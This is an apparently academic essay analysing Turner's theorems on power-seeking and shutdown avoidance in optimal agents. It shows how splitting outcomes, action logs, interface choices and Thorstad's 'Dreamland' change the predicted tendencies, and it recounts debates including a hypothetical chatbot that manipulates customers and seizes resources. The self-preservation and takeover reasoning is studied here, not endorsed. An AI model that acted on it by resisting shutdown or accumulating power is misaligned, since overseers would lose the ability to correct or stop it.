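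The theorem about copies holds for both descriptions but favours a different door in each. The right side contains a copy of the left when there is one garden outcome, and the left side contains a copy of the right when there are three.

This happens even if the starting goal assigns every bench the same value. Suppose the agent wants to be in the garden, so the garden is worth 1 and the other rooms 0. The orbit has three goals, one for each place, and two of them favour the right-hand door. After the split, the same goal assigns 1 to each of the three benches and 0 to the kitchen and library. There are ten ways to distribute three 1s among five outcomes. The kitchen and library can take only two of the 1s, so at least one must go to a bench. Left is strictly better for one goal in the new orbit and equally good for the other nine, so right is never strictly better. Most goals in the new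 orbit assign different values to different benches, even though the starting goal doesn't.

By choosing how finely to split each side, a modeller can make the probability that left is optimal any fraction p/q strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are a outcomes on the left and b on the right. Split each outcome on the left into b × p new ones, and each outcome on the right into a × (q − p). The left then has abp outcomes and the right has ab(q − p), so left is optimal with probability

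abp / (abp + ab(q − p)) = p/q.

With one outcome on the left and two on the right, a modeller who wants a probability of 3/4 for the left can split the left outcome into six and leave the right alone, which gives 6/8. To get 1/10, the modeller can split the left outcome into two and each right outcome into nine, which gives 2/20. The probability can't reach 0 or 1 as long as each side has at least one outcome.

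This affects any claim about what most goals would favour. For example, Turner (2022) predicts in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A claim about "most" objectives requires a list of possible objectives, and that list depends on which outcomes an objective can tell apart.

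The modeller cannot split outcomes arbitrarily, however, because the agent must be able to choose between the new outcomes. A machine that is still running can choose between many ways of running, but it can't choose between ways of being off once it is switched off. A finer description of what the machine can bring about will therefore often add far more outcomes for a running machine than for one that is off. This is a reasonable argument for expecting most goals to favour staying on, provided that the outcomes are states of the world and not, for example, action logs.

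### Even splits

If the modeller splits every outcome into the same number of new ones, the predicted choice does not change. With k benches in the garden, k chairs in the kitchen and k in the library, left is optimal with probability k/3k = 1/3, whatever k is. The ranking by POWER also stays the same, since 2k outcomes always give more than k. But the difference in POWER shrinks. Without the split, going left gives 1/2 and going right gives 2/3, a difference of about 0.17. With k = 10, these become 10/11 and 20/21, which differ by only about 0.04. In general the difference is

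2k/(2k + 1) − k/(k + 1) = k / ((k + 1)(2k + 1)),

or roughly 1/(2k) when k is large. Suppose a safety rule forbade any choice that gave an agent over 0.1 more POWER than the alternative. The rule would forbid going right under the coarse description and allow it under the fine one.

With uniform rewards, converting each POWER value p to p/(1 − p) undoes the shrinkage. The result is the number of final states within reach, which is 10 on the left and 20 on the right in this example. The right still has twice as many as the left after any even split. But this correction amounts to counting options again, and it doesn't help with uneven splits.

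Turner and colleagues point out that many environments have a regular structure that a model can describe with several independent factors. For example, a robot's position might consist of a room number and a place within the room. If the model also lists the colour of a light the robot carries, it splits each outcome by the colours the robot can set there. The split is even if the robot can set the same colours everywhere, and uneven if it can set them only in some places.

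The timing of a choice also matters when the agent is impatient. As γ approaches 0, the agent compares only the next states. If these are the garden and a corridor leading to the other rooms, each is equally likely to be the better one, so left is optimal with probability 1/2. Suppose the modeller then lists three benches in the garden. If the agent has to enter the garden before choosing a bench, the probability is still 1/2. If it can go directly to any of the three, left is optimal with probability 3/4. A modeller who merges the two steps may not think of this as changing the list of outcomes.

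### What the goals are about

Turner and Tadepalli describe a case in which two kinds of outcome lead to opposite predictions about the same action. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If goals assign values to the first action itself, the other four actions together do at least as well as climbing down for at least four fifths of every orbit. If goals instead assign values to what is on the screen much later, and any action except climbing down would kill the player, then most goals favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens than a dead one.

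Turner and Tadepalli also consider whether the player would leave the first room within 1,000 steps. They divide the number of final screens that require leaving by the number that don't, and round down to get the n in their bound. If 50,000 screens required leaving and 1,000 did not, an optimal player would leave for at least 50 times as many goals as it would stay. Many of these screens differ only in the score or in the items the player has collected. If the game stopped displaying the score, there would be fewer distinct screens, and the two counts might fall by different proportions, which could change the bound. The bound depends on how much of the game's state the screen displays, as well as on how much the player can do.

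### Listing an action twice

Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to each possible next state with the same probabilities, like the two 0 buttons on the same wire. Adding an equivalent action gives the agent more policies but no new visit distributions, so V*(s) stays the same for every reward function, and so does POWER. With the second 0 button, the stop/go machine has 27 sequences of presses instead of 8, but its POWER after "go" is still 8/9.

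Optimality probabilities don't change either. The new button is optimal for exactly the same goals as the old one, and every other action is optimal for the same goals as before. Adding the two buttons' probabilities together would count the same goals twice. All of this assumes that goals don't depend on which button the agent pressed. If the outcome includes which button was pressed, listing the second button also splits outcomes.

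Tarsney adds the rule that the agent breaks ties by choosing at random, with equal probability, between options of equal expected utility. Suppose a particular goal makes left and right equally good. If the modeller lists left twice and treats the copies as separate options, the agent goes left with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. But if the values are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, different outcomes almost never tie, so the effect disappears from the average over goals.

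Real agents don't always find the best plan, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency towards larger sets of outcomes requires only that the decision rule be retargetable, not that it be optimal. A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single shuffling turns every goal that makes it favour the first set into a goal that makes it favour the second.

In one example, Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. A maximiser picks a fruit under four of the six orders, and so does a minimiser, which always picks the lowest-valued outcome. A chooser that picks a final state at random gets a fruit with probability 2/3 under every order. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, and neither is a learning algorithm that explores too poorly to find the fruit.

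Turner and Tadepalli present this as evidence that the tendency is broad, because it appears even in agents that are far from rational. But it suggests that the tendency comes mostly from the number of outcomes on each side. If Pac-Man could choose between three kinds of death and the modeller listed them separately, the maximiser, the minimiser and the random chooser would all tend towards death.

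### Rules that sample from a list of plans

Some of the rules that Turner and Tadepalli study are partly random. One is the softmax rule, or Boltzmann rationality, which gives an option with expected utility u a probability proportional to e^(u/T). The temperature T controls how random the choice is. At low temperatures, the rule almost always picks the best option.

Turner and Tadepalli apply these rules to sets of lotteries over outcomes. A set contains each lottery only once, so two plans with exactly the same consequences count as one. A program that applies the same rule to a list of plans counts duplicates separately. Given two equally good plans, it picks each with probability 1/2, but if one of them is listed twice, it picks that plan with probability 2/3 at any temperature.

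More generally, listing a plan k times has the same effect as raising its utility by T × ln k, because

k · e^(u/T) = e^((u + T ln k)/T).

Suppose going right is worth 1, going left is worth 0, and T = 1. The program goes left with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. If the list contains left three times, this rises to 3/(3 + e), or about 52%, so the program makes the worse choice more often than not. At T = 0.1, the list would need more than 22,000 copies of left to make left more likely than right.

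A satisficer picks at random from all the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. With options worth 9, 6 and 2 and a threshold of 5, it picks each of the first two with probability 1/2. Listing the option worth 6 twice raises the probability of picking it to 2/3, while listing the option worth 2 any number of times changes nothing. Unlike the softmax rule, a satisficer ignores how far an option is above the threshold. If its list contained the option worth 6 ninety-nine times and the option worth 9 once, it would pick the better one 1% of the time.

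Copies of a bad plan can also affect the choice between good ones. A quantiliser picks at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best 10%. With ten different plans and a 10% cutoff, it always picks the best. If the list also contains ten extra copies of the worst plan, the best 10% consists of two plans, so the quantiliser picks the second best half the time. Another rule draws two plans at random, with repeats allowed, and follows the better one. Given one good and one bad plan, it follows the bad one only if both draws are bad, which has a probability of 1/4. Listing the bad plan twice raises this to 4/9.

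Applying the rules to sets of lotteries removes exact duplicates, but not near-duplicates. Three benches in the garden are three different outcomes, so they remain separate members of the set even if they have equal value under the goal. For a maximiser with that goal, the split makes no difference to the choice between garden and library. A softmax chooser or a satisficer would treat the split as if the garden were listed three times.

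A program can avoid some of these effects by choosing an outcome first and then a way to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An extra road to a town doesn't make a driver who picks destinations at random more likely to go there. But this method still requires a list of outcomes, and listing a town's districts separately would make the driver more likely to visit that town.

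Copies also matter to an agent that is still learning what its actions do. Turner and colleagues describe an MDP with an astronomically large number of actions. After going left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. After going right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. With IID uniform rewards, an agent that knows where every action leads has a POWER of 2/3 after going left and 3/4 after going right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth final state. It can expect to find two final states on the left and one on the right, so in practice going left gives it more power.

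Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such agents, replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. At the start of this MDP, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find three of the final states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. This measure can depend on the number of equivalent actions, because that number affects what the agent discovers. The dependence reflects a fact about the agent if it really tries each of these actions separately, but if the copies exist only in the modeller's list, adding more of them shouldn't change the result.

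### When most goals leave the most powerful state

The more powerful position is not always the one that most goals favour, although it was in all the examples with doors. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post correcting an earlier interpretation of Turner's results, gives the example of a student choosing between college, which leads to two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third. The student can also go to college after trade school, so trade school gives access to all three careers and college to only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the student's favourite, the student goes straight to college two thirds of the time, because going to trade school first would only delay a career that requires college.

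Turner and colleagues prove the general point with a small MDP that has the same numbers. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. For most goals, the additional option is useless and reaching it is a detour. The predicted choice is more likely to follow the POWER ranking when the agent faces a fork and each branch leads to final states that the other can't reach. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

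An agent can already be in its most powerful state and still, for most goals, do better by leaving. Suppose a visitor to a museum can stay in the lobby for good, or go through a one-way door to a gallery with four rooms and settle in one of them. With IID uniform rewards and little discounting, the lobby has a POWER of 5/6, because it offers five places to end up, and the gallery has 4/5. But staying in the lobby is optimal with a probability of only 1/5. For the other four fifths of goals, the visitor should leave immediately for the less powerful gallery, because keeping every option open is useful only until the visitor picks one.

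If the lobby has five chairs and the modeller lists each as a separate outcome, staying in the lobby is optimal with probability 5/9, so it is now the best choice for most goals. The lobby still has more POWER than the gallery, with 9/10 compared to the gallery's unchanged 4/5. No way of splitting outcomes could reverse this ranking, because the visitor can do everything from the lobby that they can do from the gallery.

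## From final states to full histories

Most of the splits so far have divided one place into several, such as a garden into benches. A description can also add detail about time, by recording what happened on the way to the final state.

### The stop/go machine at four grains

The earlier count of eight final screens for the stop/go machine depends on all three digits staying on display. Suppose instead that each digit replaces the one before it, so the final screen after "go" shows a single 0 or 1. After "stop", the screen is still blank.

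With IID goals, the probability that "go" is optimal is again its share of the outcomes. The POWER columns are calculated with uniform values and little discounting, and with each outcome treated as a final state.

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes after "go" | Outcomes after "stop" | Probability that "go" is optimal | POWER after "go" | POWER after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or running | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
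| Last screen | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of screens | 8 | 1 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of screens and presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 8/9 | 8/9 |

Each description in the table is finer than the one above it. The second divides "running" by the last digit, and the third also uses the two digits before it, so that a final 1 becomes 0‑0‑1, 0‑1‑1, 1‑0‑1 or 1‑1‑1. Neither divides "stopped", because all blank screens look the same. Adding the presses divides the blank sequence into eight but changes nothing after "go", where the screen has already shown every press. The tendency to choose "go" therefore increases with the second and third descriptions, then disappears when the presses are added.

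The probability rises more in a longer task. With ten presses instead of three, there are 1,024 sequences of screens after "go", so "go" is optimal with probability 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. Recording the presses returns the probability to 1/2.

The probability that "go" is optimal falls as the record includes more of the three presses. If it contains only the first press, the blank sequence becomes two outcomes and the probability is 8/10. With the first two presses it is 8/12, and with all three it is 8/16. The probability falls below 1/2 if a modeller lists the second 0 button only after "stop" and a record of all three presses distinguishes the two 0 buttons. There are then 27 outcomes after "stop" and 8 after "go", so "go" is optimal with probability 8/35, or about 23%. The duplicate button, which made no difference when goals concerned only the screen, matters once they can concern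 the presses.

### Goals over histories

Turner has compared three kinds of goal, which correspond to the last three rows of the table. Turner found a moderate tendency to stay alive for reward functions over states, and a very strong one for utility functions over observation histories, which include everything the agent sees, in order. There was no such tendency for utility functions over action-observation histories, which also include everything the agent does.

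Turner's example is an agent that looks at a grid of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the image. Suppose the grid has four pixels and the agent starts by flipping the second. It has 49 flips left, with four possibilities each. Comparing each image with the next shows which pixel the agent flipped, so different choices always give different observation histories. It can produce

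4⁴⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁹

of them, while an agent that dies can produce only one. If the goal assigns IID values to observation histories, dying is better than flipping the second pixel with a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹.

For goals over final states, Turner counts 16 images that a surviving agent could end with, one for each way of colouring four pixels, which makes survival optimal with probability 16/17. But the agent can reach only 8 of them. It has to flip exactly one pixel at each step, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even. After 50 flips, the number is even if it started even and odd if it started odd, which rules out half of the images. The correct probability is therefore 8/9. Turner's comparison still holds, since 8/9 is even further from near-certainty than 16/17.

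The gap between histories and final states is also large in bigger grids. With 100 × 100 pixels, the surviving agent has 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories but only about 10¹³³ final images, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the final image and two flips of the same pixel cancel. The results also cover partial losses of control. If flipping the first pixel limited the agent to two of the four pixels instead of killing it, the agent would have 2⁴⁹ observation histories after that choice and about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ times as many after the alternative.

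Histories outnumber states because different routes can lead to the same state, and a goal over histories can treat those routes differently. Many ordinary goals do this. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether this has happened. Similarly, someone who wants to play a great song from beginning to end won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they have already played the rest.

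But goals over histories can also make any behaviour optimal. The same essay describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if they care only about which city they are in, but if they care about the whole history, they may like round trips.

When the history includes the agent's actions, a symmetry removes the tendency. In the stop/go machine, each history that begins with "stop" can be paired with the one that begins with "go" and has the same presses, such as stop‑0‑1‑1 with go‑0‑1‑1. If "stop" is strictly better for a goal, swapping the two values in every pair moves the highest value to the "go" side and produces a goal for which "go" is strictly better. Swapping again restores the original goal, so each goal that favours "stop" has exactly one partner that favours "go".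 The two partners are in the same orbit, so every orbit contains equally many of each. Sequences of screens can't be paired this way, because eight sequences on one side would have to share a single blank one on the other.

The same argument applies to the pixel grid if the history includes the flips that a dead agent attempts, because either first action can then be followed by 4⁴⁹ histories. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for randomly drawn goals of this kind will tend to look like random twitching. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying if changing their goals redirects their actions rather than the final outcomes, but add that such agents also seem less useful. This is plausible, because people usually want a machine to achieve a result, not to press buttons in a particular order.

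### The unread blog

A forum commenter called ofer turned this into an objection to POWER. Suppose the student choosing between college and trade school describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, different courses of action can never lead to the same state, because the blog entries differ, so a diagram in which paths could meet again becomes a tree. If the student also has the same number of actions at every step, the tree is regular, meaning every fork has the same number of branches. With IID rewards, ofer argued, every state then has the same POWER, although the blog hasn't changed the student's prospects.

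In a finite tree, POWER falls as the machine uses up its choices. When the stop/go machine has an action log, it has 16 final states ahead of it at the start, 8 after its first choice, and then 4, 2 and 1. With uniform rewards, its POWER falls from 16/17 to 8/9, 4/5, 2/3 and finally 1/2. But the alternatives at any one step always have equal POWER, so the measure can't rank one above another, which is enough to support the objection. In a tree that never ends, every state has the same tree ahead of it, so POWER is equal everywhere.

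The argument also requires the number of actions to stay constant, but in chess some positions allow many more legal moves than others. Even if the outcome were a complete score sheet, moves that kept more options open would lead to more score sheets. Such differences in number can affect how well a program plays. Beal and Smith gave a chess program random scores for positions in place of a sensible evaluation, and it played better the further ahead it searched. This is probably because the best random scores tend to lie in the branches with the most positions, so the program favours moves that leave its pieces free to move, which is useful in real chess too.

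Turner called the blog a "really weird" modelling choice and argued that the POWER rankings hold under many reasonable ones. ofer replied that the blog is unnecessary, because a state that gives the location of every atom would already distinguish any two courses of action. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* similarly argues that the traveller never strictly returns to the same state, because they arrive back in San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip.

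ofer also claimed that any deterministic, time-reversible world already contains an action log. In such a world, the present state determines the one before it. Someone who knew the present state exactly could work backwards through every earlier state and infer each action from the change it made, unless two actions would have made exactly the same change. This requires more than being able to undo every action. The agent in the pixel grid can undo any flip by repeating it, but the image alone doesn't show which pixel it flipped last.

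Physics seems to be reversible in this sense, as the essay about the traveller acknowledges in a footnote. In principle, the present state of the universe might therefore show whether someone read the book in each past year. The essay sets this aside because expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. Turner agrees that a reversible world has the same effect as an action log, but only if the agent observes the whole state. For example, pressing the buttons after "stop" might warm them slightly, but a goal that concerns only the screen can't depend on that warmth.

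Another of ofer's examples is a sales chatbot whose state consists of all the text that it and the customer have written. The modeller must decide whether this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Suppose the chatbot chooses one of ten messages at each of five turns, the customer's replies depend only on those messages, and one of the ten opening messages makes the customer leave immediately. If the transcript ends there, this opening leads to one transcript and the other nine together lead to 90,000, so avoiding it is optimal with probability 90,000/90,001. If the transcript continues with messages that nobody reads, every opening leads to 10,000 transcripts, so avoiding the bad one is optimal with probability only 9/10, the same as for any other opening.

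Turner agreed that POWER is constant in the second model but didn't consider this a problem. Nothing that happens in that model can change the chatbot's ability to write, so most goals have nothing in particular to favour. ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer, take control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this describes what one goal, such as maximising sales, might favour. If every sequence of messages leads to a different state of the world, the diagram is the same as for an agent that types strings into numbered slots. No one would expect most goals over filled slots to favour certain strings, and calling the filled slots "states of the world" doesn't change how many goals favour each string.

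Turner is right about the number of goals, but ofer was using the instrumental convergence thesis differently. Turner took it to be about most of the goals that a model can express, while ofer preferred Bostrom's looser "wide range" of goals, weighted by how likely people are to encounter an AI system that pursues them. Goals about sales are a very small share of the goals a model can express, but they could have considerable weight under ofer's reading.

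### Carrying the goals over

Turner answers the action log by separating the new description from the new goals that usually come with it. Every result stays the same if a modeller first draws values for the coarse outcomes, then splits those outcomes and gives each fine outcome the value of the coarse outcome it came from.

To prove this, write f(x) for the coarse outcome to which a fine outcome x belongs, and let u be a goal over coarse outcomes. The carried-over goal is u′(x) = u(f(x)). If a plan leads to x with probability p(x), its expected utility under u′ is

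Σₓ p(x) · u(f(x)) = Σₒ u(o) · P(o),

where P(o) is the sum of p(x) over all the fine outcomes x that belong to o. But P(o) is just the probability that the plan leads to the coarse outcome o, so the right-hand side is the plan's expected utility under u. Every plan is therefore worth the same under both goals. Since a re-description leaves the agent with the same plans, the best plan and its value don't change either. This is true for each goal separately, so it is also true for optimality probabilities and for averages such as POWER.

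In an MDP, the same argument applies to the reward at each step. An action log would also let the agent base its decisions on its past actions, but this can't improve on the best policy, because the rewards and the possible next steps still depend only on the coarse state.

Suppose the modeller of the stop/go machine draws one value for each possible last screen (blank, 0 or 1). Adding the action log creates sixteen outcomes. If each outcome keeps the value of its last screen, the eight after "stop" all have the blank screen's value, while four of those after "go" have the value of 0 and four have the value of 1. "Go" is then still optimal with probability 2/3. The probability is 1/2 if the modeller instead draws sixteen new values, and 8/9 if the modeller carries over values drawn for sequences of screens. The sixteen outcomes are the same in all three cases, so the probabilities differ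 because the distributions of goals differ, not because the machine is described differently.

The same applies to shutdown. Turner points out that if most reward functions in the original model favour avoiding shutdown, they still do when carried over to the model with a log. These reward functions are unusual as a group because none of them depends on the log.

For results about orbits, the modeller has to shuffle a goal's values before carrying them over to full histories. Suppose a goal gives the blank screen a value of 1 and the other two final states a value of 0. Shuffling these three values gives three goals, two of which favour "go". If the modeller carries the original goal over first, eight outcomes have a value of 1 and eight have a value of 0, and these values can be shuffled in 12,870 ways. "Go" is strictly better in one of these, "stop" is strictly better in another, and the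 two actions tie in the remaining 12,868.

One set of goals that Turner and Tadepalli consider for *Montezuma's Revenge* works like carried-over goals. Each goal gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet in the player's inventory, whatever else is on the screen, so displaying or hiding the score would not affect these goals.

Goals can't always be carried over in the other direction, because a preference for 0‑1‑1 over 1‑0‑1 can't be expressed using last screens alone. The lemma also doesn't determine the level of detail at which the modeller should sample goals. Turner thinks the agent's design fixes the description, while ofer wanted a distribution that gives more weight to simple goals.

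### How much a log should matter

ofer was not satisfied with this answer. Anyone can add an action log to any environment, however large and complex, without influencing anything else in it. A log that makes up a tiny part of the world shouldn't change what most goals favour, ofer argued, and it made no sense to ofer that adding one could make the instrumental convergence thesis stop applying.

Turner replied that the size of the log matters less than what it records. ofer had suggested that a security camera could serve as the log. But once a robot is destroyed, it can no longer affect what the camera films, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction apply. The log in ofer's argument keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, and Turner called this supernatural. ofer answered that the robot could instead be shut in a box, unable to affect anything outside. If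 the box is small compared with the rest of the environment, this is practically equivalent to being dead, yet the robot's movements inside the box still produce different states.

The stop/go machine is like the robot in the box, because its buttons still go down after "stop". If "stop" also locked the buttons, it would lead to only one history, and "go" would be optimal with probability 8/9 even with a complete log. Whether a shut-down system can still leave distinguishable traces depends on the system, and is a separate question from whether a goal takes account of those traces.

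Turner also argued that a log makes it easy to write a goal that rewards any chosen series of actions. The goal gives a reward of 1 if the log begins with that series and 0 otherwise. Without a log, this can be much harder. Turner challenged ofer to write a reward function over the states of Pac-Man that makes it optimal to begin by circling the level anticlockwise. ofer didn't see why this mattered, since with or without a log it is trivial to write a goal that favours no particular means, such as one that values every state equally.

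The difficulty arises partly because a physically tiny log can add an enormous number of outcomes. A record of 100 presses of 0 or 1 fits into 13 bytes, but it can multiply the number of outcomes by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. IID goals give almost all of these outcomes different values, so a typical goal is as sensitive to the contents of those 13 bytes as to anything else in the world. Few people would build a system with such a goal on purpose. This makes ofer's complaint a good reason not to draw new IID goals for every description, but it does not affect the lemma. In practice, ofer and Turner held similar views, because Turner also expected the goals that people might give an AI system to be structured enough that most would favour the same means.

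Thorstad has a moral example that supports ofer's intuition. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. There are two ways to assign these values, and one of them gives robbery the higher value. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. Thorstad doubts that the longer list makes it much more likely that he could have turned out a criminal. He uses the example against the claim that an AI system with shutdown-seeking values is lucky to have them because most permutations of those values favour staying on. By the same reasoning, if eight possible logs don't make "stop" more attractive than one log does in the stop/go machine, eight sequences of digits don't by themselves make "go" more attractive either.

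## Whether the agent's design settles the description

In the examples so far, the modeller could choose how finely to list the outcomes. Turner argues that this freedom disappears with an actual machine, because the engineers who built it have already chosen. They had to decide what the program receives at each step, such as a camera image or a game screen, and what it can send back, such as a number from 1 to 10 that goes to a motor. Turner calls these decisions the state encoding and the action encoding, and together they form the interface between the agent and its environment. The environment then determines which inputs can follow which outputs. On this view, only the rewards are left to specify.

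### Pac-Man and the five googolplex endings

Turner illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. At one point, moving left takes Pac-Man into a ghost and ends the game, after which the final screen stays on display. Moving right lets the game continue. If the agent hardly discounts the future, most reward functions over screens favour moving right, because dying leaves the agent with one final screen when it could still have reached many others, including "game over" screens with more dots eaten.

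If the red ghost led to 5 googolplex different endings that merely look alike, dying at once would be optimal for most goals, because so many outcomes would be on the left. (A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.) Turner accepts this inference but calls the claim about the endings "both falsifiable and false". Anyone who knows the encoding can check the claim, because it is about the encoding. The claim also implies that a programmer could write a reward function that gives different rewards for different versions of the ending, which is impossible if the program's input is the same in all of them.

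A rough calculation shows that the claim is far from true. A screen with 100,000 pixels and 16 colours can show about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images. Distinguishing 5 googolplex endings would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Claims about smaller numbers can also be checked. If someone says the ghost leads to three endings, an engineer can check whether the input ever differs between them.

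Turner's argument requires that, apart from chance, what the agent receives next depends only on its present input and its latest action. The stop/go machine's screen does not meet this condition, because it is blank both after "stop" and after "go" until the first digit appears. Pressing 1 at that point makes a 1 appear after "go" but changes nothing after "stop". To meet the condition, the input would also need, for example, a light that shows which choice the machine has made and a counter for the presses.

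The condition therefore rules out only some coarse descriptions. If a description meets it, adding a log of every past action produces a more detailed description that also meets it. Only the encoding the engineers used can limit how much detail belongs in the model.

### Choosing the interface

Adam Shimi, who debated the argument with Turner, agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. In Shimi's view, the argument only moves the subjective decision earlier, because someone has to choose the interface. Shimi imagined a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction leads to one of the two final states. With IID goals, each final state is optimal with probability 1/2, so there is no longer a tendency to survive.

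This example does not easily meet Turner's condition. If a single input stands for every screen on which Pac-Man is alive, the same move can be fatal when a ghost is right beside him and harmless when none is, so the input leaves out something that affects what happens next. The three-state model is accurate only if Pac-Man can't die after the first move. Other simplifications don't cause this problem. The high score at the top of the screen has no effect on the ghosts, so engineers can include it in the input or leave it out.

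Shimi suggested that engineers' needs limit the choice of encoding. Engineers want an interface that is simple to work with, which favours fewer states and actions and rules out ofer's unread blog. They also want an agent that performs well, which requires more detail than the three-state Pac-Man provides. Shimi doubted that there is one perfect encoding but expected reasonable ones to be similar enough that the tendency to seek power would probably be the same in all of them.

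That may be true of Pac-Man, but it isn't true in general. In the example of the garden with three benches, one robot's camera might be sharp enough to tell the benches apart and another's might not. Both interfaces are simple, and either robot could find its way around. But with IID goals, going to the garden is optimal with probability 3/5 for the first robot and 1/3 for the second.

Shimi also worried that people might have to watch optimal agents to find out which model is correct. This would defeat the purpose of the theory, because in the worst case those agents might take over the world. Turner replied that nobody needs to run the agents, since the encodings and the workings of the environment determine the model.

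By the end, the two were close. Shimi agreed that a given design fixes the states and actions. Turner agreed that there need not be one correct encoding, and set out a procedure for making forecasts. The forecaster starts with the environment, considers the encodings that engineers might use, decides for each one which rewards they would be likely to assign, and then applies the theorems. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a coarse encoding under which survival is optimal with probability 0.5, and an 80% chance of a finer one under which the probability is 0.99. The forecast is then

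0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89.

The 20% is a personal estimate about a question that the engineers will eventually settle. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim this was so.

The largest gap in this procedure is the step about rewards. An interface determines which goals engineers can express in terms of the agent's inputs, but not which goals they will choose. When all sixteen histories of the stop/go machine were kept distinct, the probability that "go" was optimal was 1/2, 2/3 or 8/9, depending only on how the modeller drew the goals. Another participant in the discussion objected that rewards often come from a source separate from the agent's sensors. For example, a cleaning robot might have only a camera, while its reward comes from an owner who can smell whether the kitchen is clean. That reward isn't a function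 of the robot's input. Turner asked for a concrete example and said that the argument wasn't about how people express rewards in practice.

### Dreamland as a test of the argument

Thorstad's Dreamland, the closed network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, raises the question of what an interface can settle. In the original model, a small MDP from Turner and colleagues, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Left and right each lead to a room with two places. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it gets there.

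If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of either room, the theorem about copies implies that most goals favour it over either room, at any discount rate. Three dreams are enough if the agent can stay in any dream as well as move between them. More dreams make the tendency stronger. An agent that hardly discounts the future can do no better in the rooms than the best of their four places. With k dreams and IID goals, entering Dreamland is therefore optimal with a probability of at least k/(k + 4), which is 96% for 96 dreams.

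In Thorstad's dilemma, either most agents would enter Dreamland, or they would value the dreams alike and the number of states was never good evidence. If most agents would enter, he argues, the theorems don't identify a durable threat, one that engineers can't easily fix. Engineers could teach agents about Dreamland, and an agent that refused to shut down could still be persuaded to count sheep.

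Turner's best answer depends on whether Dreamland is a false description of the machine, a finer description of it or a real addition to it. If "shutdown" means that someone cuts the power, the machine receives no input and sends no output, so Turner could dismiss the dreams along with the 5 googolplex endings. If "shutdown" means a standby mode in which the program could always choose between many internal activities, the finer diagram is correct. The theorem still holds, but anyone who used the old diagram to predict that most goals would favour avoiding standby now has to predict the opposite.

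If engineers build Dreamland as something new, Turner could accept that most goals over the enlarged set of states favour entering, but deny that this gives engineers an easy fix. Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent values some dreams more than others. A machine that wants to make paperclips has no reason to enter, because the number of paperclips is the same in every dream. To attract it, engineers would have to make it care about differences between dreams. If each goal gives every dream the value it used to give shutdown, entering Dreamland is optimal exactly as often as shutting down was, which is at most a quarter of the time for an agent that hardly discounts.

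On this answer, goals may assign the same value to similar states. Thorstad thinks that most of the theorems no longer help once we ask how agents evaluate states. That seems too strong, because one can merge the states that an agent values equally and apply the same theorems to the smaller model. But he is right that the theorems don't determine which states to merge, and that question arises for the rooms as much as for Dreamland. In the original model, avoiding shutdown is optimal with a probability of at least 3/4. If every goal assigns the same value to all the places within a room, there are only three endings and the probability falls to 2/3. If every goal also assigns the same value to both rooms, it falls to 1/2.

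### Permuted goals and actual agents

Another of Thorstad's objections would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of states. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two places in the left-hand room at 2 each, two places in the right-hand room at 1 each, and the remaining three states at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swaps values with one of the places in the right-hand room, the agent goes right instead. There are 1,680 ways to distribute these eight values among the states. If only the long-run average reward counts, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, or about 19%.

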